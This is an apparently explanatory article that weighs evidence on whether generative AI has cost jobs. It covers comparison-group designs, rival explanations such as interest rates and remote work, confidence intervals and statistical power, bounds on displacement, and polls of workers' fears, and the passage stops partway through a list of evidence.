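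The third condition fails when displaced workers take jobs in the comparison group. Suppose each group has 1,000 workers, AI eliminates 100 exposed jobs, and 60 of the displaced workers find jobs in less exposed occupations. Exposed employment falls by 10% and comparison employment rises by 6%, so the estimate is −16 percentage points, although AI eliminates only 10% of exposed jobs. Total employment falls by 40 out of 2,000, or 2%. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, warn that such moves can enlarge the measured decline.

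Spillovers can also make the estimate too small. If laid-off office workers stop eating out and restaurants cut staff, the comparison group shrinks too.

### Placebo tests and earlier recessions

A placebo test repeats the comparison for a period or group that AI cannot have affected. If a similar effect appears, something other than AI can produce the result.

Experienced workers serve as a partial placebo group in the ADP study, since AI can affect them too. They work in the same occupations as young workers, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among them. This is evidence against a general slump in those occupations, but not against causes that mainly hurt beginners.

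Earlier recessions are a cleaner test because generative AI did not exist then. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses the Quarterly Workforce Indicators for 21 states to compare the most exposed fifth of industries with the rest. Its triple difference is the gap between exposed and other industries for workers aged 22 to 24, minus the same gap for workers aged 35 to 44. The table shows employment changes in log points, which are close to percentages for small changes.

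| Group | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–09 recession and aftermath | Recent period, to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −10.8 | −25.9 | −14.3 |
| Young, other industries | +6.2 | −9.0 | +8.2 |
| Older, exposed industries | −6.8 | −7.7 | +2.3 |
| Older, other industries | −6.5 | −10.1 | +6.9 |
| Triple difference | −16.8 | −19.3 | −17.8 |

The recent triple difference is about as large as those after the two recessions, so its size alone is not evidence that AI caused it. Young people in these industries seem unusually vulnerable when hiring weakens.

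But in the earlier episodes, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs. Recently their employment rose slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount. The recent decline also happened without a recession. When Meng and Chen repeated the calculation for 30 overlapping three-year periods outside the 2007–2009 recession, the middle 95% of results lay between −8.4 and +8.3. The recent decline is therefore as large as in a recession, but without a general loss of jobs. AI could explain this, but so could a slump limited to industries that employ many office workers.

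Meng and Chen also randomly shuffled the exposure labels among industries 999 times. When any industry could receive any label, a gap as large as the real one almost never appeared (p = 0.002). When they shuffled labels only within broad sectors, such a gap appeared about 12% of the time. The evidence that young workers did badly in exposed sectors is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI exposure mattered within a sector.

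### Testing the rival explanations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues re-estimated the employment gap in ADP's payroll data while controlling for other possible causes. To control for remote work, for example, they compared occupations that offer similar amounts of it. The table shows how much less young people's employment grew in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth, from November 2022 to June 2026.

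| Control | Difference in growth, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Controlling for another cause of job loss removes its influence from an estimate of AI's effect only if researchers measure that cause well. If they measure it poorly, adding the control may barely change the estimate even if that cause contributed to the job losses.

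### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. If higher rates caused the job losses, the losses should be largest in the occupations most sensitive to borrowing costs, start in 2022, and ease once rates stop rising.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in a February 2026 note that occupations exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction jobs, for instance, are highly sensitive to rates but have little exposure to AI. Young workers in the most exposed occupations did worse than average whether or not those occupations were sensitive to rates.

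The sensitivity measure is imperfect because it is based on the effects of interest rate changes before 2020, which worked mostly through industries that produce goods, and it doesn't distinguish young workers from older ones. It could easily miss a software company that stopped hiring because investors no longer wanted to fund years of losses.

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* finds a larger role for interest rates. Frank and colleagues used state records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the share of workers claiming unemployment benefits in each of 22 broad occupation groups. This share is usually much lower in occupations exposed to AI than in others. The gap began to shrink in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and the share in the most exposed occupations leveled off after the release.

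They then found that the advantage had moved with the Federal Reserve's interest rate, which could account for most of the change. A model that left out the interest rate showed a large and highly significant "AI effect". When the rate was added, the additional effect of exposure after ChatGPT's release was close to zero and not statistically significant.

However, the period includes only one steep rise in interest rates, so anything else that changed in 2022 and 2023 and then persisted, such as the end of the pandemic hiring boom, would fit the data about as well. Benefit claims also miss young people who were never hired, so these results don't contradict the decline in ADP's records.

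Interest rates probably explain some of the early losses. Tucker estimates that monetary policy accounts for up to a quarter of young workers' relative losses. But rates alone poorly explain why the gap in ADP's data kept widening after rates had stabilized and then begun to fall.

### The end of the pandemic hiring boom

Technology companies and other office employers hired unusually fast during the pandemic. The end of that boom alone can't explain the decline in ADP's data, because young people's relative employment fell to about 17 percentage points below its pre-pandemic level. The boom could still have led employers to hire less than they did before the pandemic, since a company that hired three years' worth of graduates in 2021 may need few new ones for a long time.

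If the end of the boom were the main cause, the losses should be concentrated in technology. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded computer occupations, the gap hardly changed, and when they excluded technology firms, it shrank only slightly.

That result also counts against a tax explanation. Beginning in 2022, Section 174 of the US tax code required companies to deduct research costs, including software developers' salaries, over five years instead of immediately. This made developers more expensive to employ, but it can't explain losses among receptionists or bookkeepers. Frank and colleagues mention the tax change only as a hypothesis.

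The timing of the first losses is one reason to doubt that AI caused them. SIEPR calls it somewhat surprising because AI models could do very little in 2022. Frank and colleagues considered whether an earlier AI tool, GitHub Copilot, might be responsible. Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, became widely available in June 2022, but it could not have affected office clerks, whose claims rose at about the same time.

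National household data suggest that much of the decline came later. Meng and Chen used the Current Population Survey to compare workers aged 22 to 25 with those aged 30 to 49. From November 2022 to June 2025, young workers' employment in exposed occupations was only 1.8 log points below its 2022 level, relative to the other groups, which is within the margin of error. From July 2025 to September 2026, it was 12.7 log points below. A decline that late fits the spread of AI agents better than an interest rate shock or a hiring correction in 2022. But the decline shrinks to 2.0 log points and is no longer statistically significant when each combination of occupation and state counts equally, so it is weak evidence.

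### Remote work

Remote work could reduce demand for beginners because they need more supervision and learn partly by working near experienced colleagues. Lambert and Schindler cite research in which engineers received 18% more feedback when they sat near their coworkers. If remote work is the cause, junior hiring should fall in occupations where remote work is common, whether or not AI can do the work.

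The effects of AI and remote work are difficult to separate because they affect mostly the same occupations. Lambert and Schindler measured remote work by the share of an occupation's job postings in 2021 and 2022 that offered at least some remote work. Across 683 occupations, the rank correlation between this share and AI exposure is 0.77. Software developers rank near the top on both measures, and electricians and janitors rank near the bottom.

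They estimated how the share of new hires going to junior workers changed from 2017–2019 to 2023–2025. The table shows the change in percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure.

| | AI exposure | Remote work exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Each tested alone | −1.34 | −1.69 |
| Both tested together | −0.41 | −1.42 |

Testing AI alone gives it credit for part of the effect of remote work:

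AI estimate alone = AI estimate with both included + overlap × remote work estimate

The overlap here is the average rise in remote work exposure for each standard deviation increase in AI exposure. The published estimates imply an overlap of about 0.65, since −0.41 + 0.65 × (−1.42) is about −1.33. Including remote work in the regression therefore shrinks the apparent effect of AI by roughly 70%, from about −1.33 to −0.41.

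Lambert and Schindler also compared firms whose jobs had similar exposure to both AI and remote work. Among these, the junior share fell about 1 percentage point more at firms that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022. They had no equivalent data on which firms adopted AI.

When two causes overlap this much, a regression tends to attribute more of the effect to the one that is measured better. The remote work measure is based on what employers offered, while the AI scores are judgments about what a 2023 chatbot could do. Lambert and Schindler ran simulations in which AI caused the whole decline but half the variation in its measure was random noise. The method wrongly attributed the decline to remote work in only 4.8% of runs. But the simulations assumed random errors, and outdated scores can be wrong in a consistent direction, for example by underrating every occupation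 in which AI agents now do most of the work.

Evidence from other data is mixed. The economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings for new workers in occupations exposed to remote work but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI, according to Temple University (2026). In ADP's data, by contrast, controlling for remote work reduces the gap by only about 3 points. Young workers more exposed to AI also did worse in occupations that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, which remote work would not explain.

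Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found that AI exposure predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. But they defined junior workers by age, while Lambert and Schindler used a data company's seniority labels. This difference in definition may partly explain the disagreement.

The pandemic and AI may also have caused job losses together. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a newsletter article, suggests that the pandemic broke junior jobs into routine tasks that machines could read. If AI then took over those tasks, the jobs would have survived had either change not happened, so no regression could cleanly divide the losses between the two.

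### Education

The pandemic disrupted the education of people who are now in their twenties. If employers avoid recent graduates because the disruption left them less prepared, young people should do badly in all occupations that require a degree, regardless of exposure to AI.

Controlling for education halves the gap in ADP's data, although that control may also remove part of AI's effect.

Frank and colleagues also found signs of a broader problem for graduates. Using more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles, they compared the classes of 2021 and 2022 with the classes of 2013 to 2020 at the same point after graduation. The recent classes got a smaller share of the jobs most exposed to AI, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT was released. They found no significant difference in a placebo test on the least exposed tenth of jobs. But recent graduates were also underrepresented in better-paid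 jobs, so the problem was not specific to work that AI can do.

Another way to test the education explanation is to look only at college graduates. Meng and Chen estimated a relative decline of 12.2 log points among graduates in the Current Population Survey from July 2025 to September 2026, almost the same as for all workers. If education alone explained the decline, it should have been much smaller among graduates. But the confidence interval runs from a fall of about 28 log points to a rise of 4, so the test is inconclusive.

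The best evidence for AI in particular is that young people's employment in ADP's data fell mainly in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks. None of the four rival explanations obviously predicts this. Meng and Chen found a difference in the same direction in the household survey, but their estimate was imprecise and depended on how they handled earlier trends.

### The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs

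Some estimates use a past trend instead of a comparison group. The November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US extends the growth in white-collar employment from 2005 to 2019 to the present. Irwin and Brown give the result:

33.4 million expected − 31.9 million actual = 1.5 million missing jobs

White-collar employment is about 1.5 million jobs, or 4.5%, below the expected number. It has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, when it was roughly 32.6 million. The other 800,000 or so, more than half of the shortfall, are jobs that were expected to be added but never were.

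The estimated number of missing jobs depends heavily on the expected growth rate. If the trend compounds for seven years after 2019, lowering the annual growth rate by 0.1 percentage points reduces the estimate by about 230,000 jobs, and lowering it by about 0.65 points reduces the estimate to zero.

The choice of base period can easily change the growth rate that much. Suppose a sector employed 25 million people in 2005, 24 million at the bottom of a recession in 2010, 29 million in 2019 and 30 million in 2026.

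| Base period | Annual growth | Expected in 2026 | Missing jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2019 | 1.1% | 31.2 million | 1.2 million |
| 2010–2019 | 2.1% | 33.6 million | 3.6 million |

The number of missing jobs triples although nothing about the sector or AI has changed. Starting the base period at the bottom of a recession means counting the recovery as normal growth. Starting in 2005, as the report does, avoids this, but any extrapolation still assumes growth would have continued at its old pace despite an aging workforce and changes in immigration.

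Extrapolating from past job growth does not identify the cause of a shortfall. Extending pre-2007 growth to 2010 would also have shown many missing jobs, although generative AI did not exist then. The shortfall here includes the effects of everything that has changed since 2019, and the researchers do not attribute it to AI alone. The report's subtitle, "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers", is less careful because it mentions only AI.

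The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs after April 2023, which suggests that the weakness was concentrated in white-collar work. But using the rest of the economy as a comparison group would require the same three conditions as any other difference-in-differences estimate.

### Checks for a causal claim

1. Find out what represents the world without AI. If it is another group of workers, check how that group differs from the exposed one. If it is a trend, check which years it covers.
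2. Look at the change in each group and in total employment as well as the gap between groups. Growth in the comparison group may account for much of the gap, and some of that growth may be displaced workers finding new jobs.
3. Look at several years before the pandemic. The decline may have begun before ChatGPT, or may only reverse an earlier boom.
4. Change the start date or base period. A conclusion that depends on one starting month is weak.
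5. Look for a placebo test. A similar gap in 2001 or 2008 shows that other causes can produce it.
6. List other shocks that hit the same workers at the same time, and check how the estimate changes when researchers control for each one. Also check how well they measured it.
7. Consider whether a control removes part of AI's own effect. If it might, treat the estimates with and without it as a range.
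8. Check whether losses are larger, and begin later, where employers actually adopted AI. Exposure scores alone can't show this.
9. Compare the timing with what AI could do. Losses in early 2022 need another explanation, while losses before AI could do the work must come from employers' expectations if AI caused them at all.

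## What a finding of no effect rules out

A study can pass all these checks and still report "no significant effect". That may mean AI has eliminated almost no jobs, or that the data were too imprecise to show the jobs it did eliminate. To tell which, a reader needs to know how large a loss the study could have missed.

### Confidence intervals and statistical power

A survey would give a slightly different estimate if it had reached other households. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. An estimate is statistically significant at the usual level if its interval excludes zero.

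Suppose two studies estimate how AI has changed employment in exposed occupations.

| | Estimate | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study A | −1% | 0.75 points | −2.5% to +0.5% |
| Study B | −5% | 4 points | −13% to +3% |

Neither Study A nor Study B finds a significant effect. But Study A rules out a loss of more than 2.5%, while Study B's best estimate is a loss of 5%, and its results are compatible with a loss of 13%. The Danish study of chatbot use resembles Study A, because its intervals rule out average effects above 2%.

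A precise null result can be more informative than a significant one. *Statistical Nonsignificance in Empirical Economics* (Abadie, 2020) points out that a significant result rules out an effect of exactly zero, which economists rarely had much reason to expect.

Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a significant effect if there is a real effect of a given size. The table shows the power of a study with a standard error of 2 percentage points.

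| True fall in employment | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| 2% | 17% |
| 4% | 52% |
| 5.6% | 80% |
| 8% | 98% |

Researchers often describe a study by the size of the effect it would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 times the standard error. An estimate must be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that for 80% of estimates to reach significance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of AI systems used as graders, reports this effect size for each of its null results.

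A study with a small enough sample will find no significant effect of almost anything. *The replication of equivalence studies* (2022) warns about this problem in replication projects. Some of them counted a null result as confirmed if the repeat was also nonsignificant, but a small sample makes that outcome more likely. Null results about AI also provide less evidence together when they share data. Anthropic, the Budget Lab, and Fairlie and Wu all used the Current Population Survey (CPS), so their errors are not independent.

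### How large an effect to expect

Whether an interval is narrow enough depends on how large an effect AI could plausibly have had. The time AI saves gives a rough idea of that size. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, track these savings with a quarterly online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64. People who used generative AI for work in the past week report how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. Everyone else is counted as saving no time.

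Survey respondents also report on how many days they used AI and for how long, with answers such as "1 to 4 hours" a day. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* (2026) uses the midpoint between the lowest and highest total hours that fit each person's answers.

| Workers | Hours worked with AI, late 2024 | Hours worked with AI, mid-2026 | Hours saved, late 2024 | Hours saved, mid-2026 |
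|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.1% | 6.3% | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Computer and mathematical | 9.2% | 15.1% | 2.6% | 4.8% |
| Business and financial | – | – | 2.0% | 2.9% |

The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives 1.6% as the starting figure for hours saved, which matches the figure for early 2025 rather than late 2024. It also cautions that self-reported savings are approximate.

If output stayed the same and employers cut an hour of work for every hour AI saved, total employment would be about 2.2% lower than without AI, or roughly 3.5 million jobs. That is many people but a small percentage for a survey to detect. Even in computer and mathematical occupations, where Bick and colleagues find much larger time savings, the loss would be under 5%. The CPS could miss a fall three times as large among young software developers.

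Actual displacement could be smaller than the hours saved, because workers may overestimate how much time they save and employers may use that time to produce more. It could also be larger, because the survey misses work that AI does without an employee, such as answering customers automatically, and hires that employers cancel because they expect AI to improve.

The savings are still small partly because many workers use AI little or not at all. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that more than 80% of occupations have at least 20% of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half.

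### Testing whether saved hours became lost jobs

Meng and Chen asked whether existing null results rule out "full conversion", in which every hour that workers report saving becomes lost employment. Their calculation starts with an equation for each occupation:

change in log employment = −q × D × exposure

Exposure is Anthropic's observed exposure score, and D converts it into the share of working time that people spend using AI. The unknown is q, the fall in log employment per unit of AI time. If q is zero, AI use has not reduced employment. The main test then works as follows:

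1. **Find the value of q under full conversion.** Over the period studied, workers saved about 0.36 hours for each hour they used AI, so q would be 0.36. The imaginary occupation with an observed exposure of 0.30 would do about 14% of its work with AI (0.46 × 0.30), and its employment would fall by about 5% (0.36 × 0.14).
2. **Compare employment in more and less exposed occupations.** Meng and Chen re-estimated the Budget Lab's comparison using the CPS from early 2022 to early 2026. Employment in the more exposed occupations grew by 0.013 more in logs, or about 1.3%. The 95% interval runs from −0.050 to 0.076, or from 4.9% less growth to 7.9% more.
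3. **Find the largest q that fits the interval.** The published figures imply that the more exposed group did about 12.7 percentage points more of its work with AI. A relative fall of 0.050 therefore corresponds to a q of about 0.39 (0.050 / 0.127).

The upper bound of 0.39 is above the full-conversion value of 0.36, so the data cannot rule out full conversion. Full conversion would have reduced relative employment by about 4.6 log points (0.36 × 0.127), and the interval includes falls of up to 5.0.

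The estimate was slightly positive, so the best guess from these data is no relative job loss. But the survey is too imprecise to distinguish no displacement from full conversion of saved hours into lost jobs. The interval implies a standard error of about 3.2 log points, so even under full conversion, the comparison would have found a significant decline only about 30% of the time.

A 90% interval, the level the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses, would run from roughly −0.040 to 0.066 and narrowly exclude full conversion. Two other comparisons by Meng and Chen come less close to excluding it, one using the CPS and the other using the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), the large employer survey. The last column is approximate and follows from their published ratios.

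| Comparison | Period | Largest relative fall in the 95% interval, log points | Relative fall under full conversion, log points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPS, Budget Lab's comparison | Early 2022 to early 2026 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| CPS, most and least exposed quarters | Late 2022 to early 2025 | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| OEWS, per standard deviation of exposure | May 2022 to May 2025 | 2.2 | 1.2–1.4 |

The OEWS null result depends on comparing occupations within the same broad group. Without that restriction, employment grew 2.7 log points less for each additional standard deviation of exposure, a statistically significant difference. But a placebo test on 2016 to 2019 showed a gap of 1.6 log points, so much of that gap may predate generative AI.

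### Assumptions and choices behind the bound

Meng and Chen state several assumptions:

- Time spent using AI rises in proportion to an occupation's exposure score.
- A given amount of AI time has the same effect on employment in every occupation.
- The workers in the AI survey are comparable to those in the employment surveys.
- The mix of occupations within each group stays constant, and job losses in one group do not affect employment in the other.
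- Without AI, differences in employment growth would have been unrelated to exposure.

Whether a null result is informative depends most on the first assumption. Across 22 broad occupation groups, AI time rose with exposure only 0.23 times as steeply as the assumption implies (interval −0.09 to 0.56). If that were also true of individual occupations, full conversion would have lowered employment in the more exposed group by only about 1% relative to the other group, a drop the CPS would have almost no chance of detecting.

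Meng and Chen also disclose that they made important choices after seeing results. They chose the cutoff date for deciding which occupations had enough data, and later dates would have lowered the estimate from 0.013 to 0.009 or 0.008. They also decided afterward how to match occupation codes across years and how to calculate the intervals.

The intervals come from a bootstrap, which recalculates the estimate many times from randomly reweighted data. With 499 repetitions, the interval for a version that removed the 2015–2019 trend excluded full conversion, but this was an artifact of using too few repetitions. With 1,996,000 repetitions, the interval had an upper bound of 0.38 and no longer excluded full conversion.

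### What stable unemployment rules out

Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory compared unemployment among workers exposed and not exposed to AI for Anthropic. Their comparison could detect a difference as small as about one percentage point. Unemployment had risen slightly more among exposed workers since ChatGPT's release, but the difference was indistinguishable from zero.

The comparison would therefore reveal what they call a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", a doubling of unemployment in the exposed group. The loss of every job held by the most exposed tenth of workers would be even clearer, since it would raise the exposed group's unemployment rate from 3% to 43% and the national rate from 4% to 13%. In July 2026, McCrory reported that newer data still showed no relative deterioration (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar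 bloodbath*).

Meng and Chen estimate a relative rise in the unemployment rate of 0.21 percentage points from November 2022 to January 2026, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.58. In a group of 40 million workers, a rise of 0.58 points would mean about 230,000 more people unemployed at any given time.

The number of lost jobs could be much larger, because people don't stay unemployed indefinitely. Suppose AI puts 10,000 people out of work each month, and 45% of the unemployed find work or stop looking each month, which is the rate Meng and Chen use. The number unemployed because of AI would level off at about 22,000, even though 360,000 jobs would have disappeared after three years. If employers hire fewer people instead of laying workers off, the exposed group's unemployment may not rise at all.

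The Anthropic study did find a possible effect on hiring. People aged 22 to 25 started jobs in the most exposed occupations at a 14% lower rate after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, although unemployment among young workers in those occupations was flat. The fall in hiring was barely statistically significant, and Massenkoff and McCrory note that some of the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs, taken different ones or returned to school.

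### Whether the data exclude mass job loss

Public debate is often about losses far larger than full conversion. In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Current data can show whether losses on that scale have already happened, but they cannot refute a forecast for later years.

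In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) argue that existing intervals are narrow enough to rule them out. They predicted each occupation's AI adoption from its 2023 exposure score and compared changes in job postings and job loss before and after ChatGPT's release. The table shows the change associated with 10 percentage points more predicted adoption.

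| Outcome | Estimate | Largest harm in the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Job postings, through February 2025 | −2.7% | About −8% |
| Workers becoming unemployed each month, through November 2025 | +0.14 points | About +0.37 points |

The limit of 0.37 points on extra monthly job loss still allows a substantial effect. About 1.1% of workers normally move from employment into unemployment each month, so an extra 0.37 points would raise that flow by a third and add up to about 4.4% of workers over a year. The result for postings depends on the exposure measure. With Anthropic's score, postings fell by a statistically significant 11%. Hartley and colleagues give this result less weight because firms that are already cutting costs may be the ones that use AI most.

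The CPS employment comparison is stronger evidence against mass job loss. If AI had eliminated a fifth of the jobs in the more exposed occupations, employment there should have fallen by about 20% relative to the others, but the interval extends only to a fall of about 5%. The comparison could miss such a loss only if employment in the exposed occupations would have grown more than 15 percentage points faster than in the others without AI, which is hard to believe. The interval does include a loss of 4%, however. The data can therefore rule out mass displacement across exposed occupations, but they cannot rule out that AI eliminated as many jobs as its reported time savings could account for.

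A small overall loss of jobs can also be a severe loss for young people. Suppose workers aged 22 to 25 hold 8% of the jobs in exposed occupations, and employers cut 1.5% of all jobs in those occupations, solely by hiring fewer people of that age. Young people's employment there falls by 19%, but a comparison of workers of all ages would probably find no effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can therefore report both a 19% gap for young workers in exposed occupations and no sign of widespread displacement.

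### How to report a null result

"Study finds AI has not cost jobs" would be a poor summary of the CPS comparison. An accurate one would be:

From early 2022 to early 2026, employment grew about 1% more in occupations more exposed to AI than in less exposed ones (95% confidence interval: 5% less to 8% more). The data are compatible with a relative loss of up to 5%, slightly more than the loss that would have resulted if every hour workers report saving with AI had been cut from employment.

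The summary gives the interval and the largest loss compatible with it, then compares that loss with a plausible effect. Without that comparison, readers cannot tell whether the study had a realistic chance of finding anything. In one setting of *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), an experiment with AI agents in markets, the smallest detectable change in the median error was 0.38, but the median error itself was 0.28. Even a method that eliminated the error could have gone undetected, so the researchers called that null result uninformative.

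To claim that an effect is negligible, researchers should decide in advance how large a loss would matter, then test whether the estimate is precise enough to rule out a loss that large. This is called equivalence testing. Jack Fitzgerald of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam found that 36% to 63% of the estimates that leading economics journals used to support claims of no effect failed even lenient versions of this test. If researchers choose the threshold after seeing the data, they can still report which losses the confidence interval excludes, but they have not shown that the losses it includes are negligible.

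A report should also name the data that would narrow the range. For the OEWS comparison, the standard error would have to shrink by 51% to 64% to exclude full conversion if the estimate stayed the same. Meng and Chen also ask for surveys that measure hours of AI use in each occupation, for the same workers as the employment data, because a larger sample would not show how much more AI the exposed occupations use.

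As AI use grows, null results will become more informative even if the surveys do not improve. If hours of AI use doubled and each hour still saved as much time, full conversion would produce a relative fall of about 9 log points. The CPS comparison would detect a fall of that size about 80% of the time.

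## Why public beliefs and labor statistics differ

Existing data rule out mass job loss across exposed occupations so far, but most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because pollsters mostly ask about the future and labor statistics describe the past.

### What Americans expect

On March 19–23, 2026, Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 adults how advancements in AI were likely to affect the number of job opportunities for people. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 70% expected a decrease, 7% an increase and 18% little difference. In April 2025, the figures were 56%, 13% and 24%. The margin of error in March was 3.3 percentage points. If the 2025 margin was similar, the margin for the change is about 5 points, so sampling error can't explain the 14-point rise in the share expecting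 a decrease.

Other pollsters have also found large majorities, including the Pew Research Center (McClain and Park, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026), Gallup with Bentley University (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026), and Marist Poll (*AI Use, September 2025*, 2025).

| Poll | What the pollster asked about | Expect fewer jobs | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | Number of job opportunities, with no time frame | 70% | 56% in April 2025 |
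| McClain and Park (Pew), June 2026 | Jobs in the US over the next 20 years | 71% | 64% in 2024 |
| Gallup, 2026 | Number of US jobs over the next 10 years | 79% | 73% in 2025 |
| Marist Poll, July 2025 | Whether AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates, or the reverse | 67% | – |

Results from different pollsters do not form a trend. Some of the rise from Quinnipiac's 56% in April 2025 to Marist's 67% in July 2025 and Gallup's 79% in 2026 comes from the wording of the questions. Marist made people choose between two statements, while Quinnipiac and Pew also offered a middle answer. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, points out that many people take a middle answer when they can. Changes within one poll are more reliable, and all three polls with an earlier result show a rise.

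None of these four questions is about whether AI has already reduced the number of jobs. Someone can expect fewer jobs by 2046 without thinking that AI has eliminated any yet, so the polls are weak evidence that most people believe mass displacement is already happening. Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, found that 79% of respondents were concerned about young people finding fewer job opportunities because of AI, but concluded that voters did not see job losses as an immediate threat. When YouGov asked workers about their own experience, only about 3% said they had lost a job to AI.

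People also worry less about their own jobs than about jobs in general. In March, 30% of employed adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, up from 21% in April 2025 and 24% in May 2023 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports a similar Gallup result, with 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. These answers are consistent with the 70% who expect fewer jobs. If AI eliminated one job in twenty, most people would be right both to expect fewer jobs and to feel safe in their own.

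People can also expect job losses without thinking AI is bad for the economy. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes an October poll of more than 7,300 adults. Those who thought AI would lead to faster economic growth outnumbered those who disagreed by 10 percentage points, but those who thought it would create more jobs were outnumbered by about 30 points.

### How likely workers think they are to lose their jobs

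Hartley and colleagues surveyed about 25,100 US workers in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026, including roughly 7,500 who used generative AI at work. Respondents estimated the chance, from 0 to 100%, that they would lose their job due to generative AI in the next two years. Such a probability is easier to compare with labor statistics than a level of concern. The average estimate was 20%. It was 25% among people who used AI at work and 18% among those who did not.

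An average probability of 20% does not mean that a fifth of workers expect to lose their jobs. About 53% of workers who did not use AI at work put their risk below 5%. If their answers averaged 2%, the other non-users' answers must have averaged about 36% to produce the group's average of 18%. Some of the high answers may not be estimates, since people often say "50%" when they don't know.

The 20% also comes from a single wave, in March 2026, when everyone who had heard of generative AI answered the question. The first wave didn't include the question, and in four other earlier waves only people who used AI at work got it. The survey therefore can't show whether the average worker's fear has grown.

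Workers seem much less worried when they choose from verbal answers. Makridis reports in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* that in most waves of a Gallup survey from 2023 to early 2026, only 3% to 4% of workers thought it very likely that new technology, automation or AI would eliminate their job within five years. In early 2026, about 19% thought it somewhat or very likely. A journalist could therefore report widespread fear or very little, depending on which survey they use and which answers they count.

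Hartley and colleagues compare their 20% figure for expected job loss to AI with workers' expectations of losing a job for any reason, which averaged 13% in a 2024 New York Fed survey. But the 13% covers one year and the 20% covers two. A 13% risk each year adds up to about 24% over two years, or less if the same people tend to lose jobs repeatedly. Expected job loss from AI may therefore be slightly lower than expected job loss from all causes, as it logically should be, though it would still account for most of the total.

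### Whether the fears are mistaken

Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant change in job postings or separations in occupations more exposed to AI, and they conclude that fears of job displacement by AI "are not borne out". Their conclusion fairly describes the labor market they studied, but the study is a weak test of those fears.

The main problem is that the data and the workers' forecasts cover different periods. The postings data end in February 2025 and the job loss data in November 2025, but the workers whose answers averaged 20% were asked in March 2026 about the period to March 2028. The data therefore can't refute their forecasts. Hartley and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether workers are correctly foreseeing displacement or misreading their own experience with AI.

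The method is also unsuited to testing the average expected risk, because it compares more exposed workers with less exposed ones, and both groups are afraid. The average expected risk was 21% among the more exposed and 16% among the less exposed. The comparison cancels out the 16 points they share, leaving an expected difference of 5 points over two years, or about 0.2 points a month. The study's confidence interval includes up to 0.37 points of extra job loss a month for every 10 points of predicted AI adoption. If predicted adoption differs by about 10 points between the two groups, the data are compatible with the extra risk that exposed workers expect.

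National totals are a better test of the average risk. About 162 million people are employed, so an average risk of 20% implies 32 million jobs lost to AI in two years, or about 1.35 million a month. Employers now lay off 1.5 to 1.8 million people a month for all reasons. If the AI losses had been spread evenly over two years starting in March 2026, AI would have caused about 11 million of the 12 to 14 million layoffs by late November. That is not credible, because layoffs are historically low and employers attribute only a tiny share of them to AI.

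The average worker could still be right, but only if nearly all of the 32 million losses occur in the remaining 16 months. That would be about 2 million a month, more than the current monthly total of all layoffs. So the average estimate is probably much too high, though the study's past data could not establish that. The same argument does not apply to the belief that there will be fewer jobs in 10 or 20 years, because current statistics provide very little evidence about that.

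### Whether using AI causes the fear

Hartley and colleagues argue that workers learn what AI can do by using it, and become afraid when they see it do a central part of their job. They offer three kinds of evidence:

- Among people who use AI at work, each additional ten hours of use a week goes with a 3.2-point higher expected risk of losing the job. The comparison is between people in the same broad occupation group and of similar age, education, race and gender.
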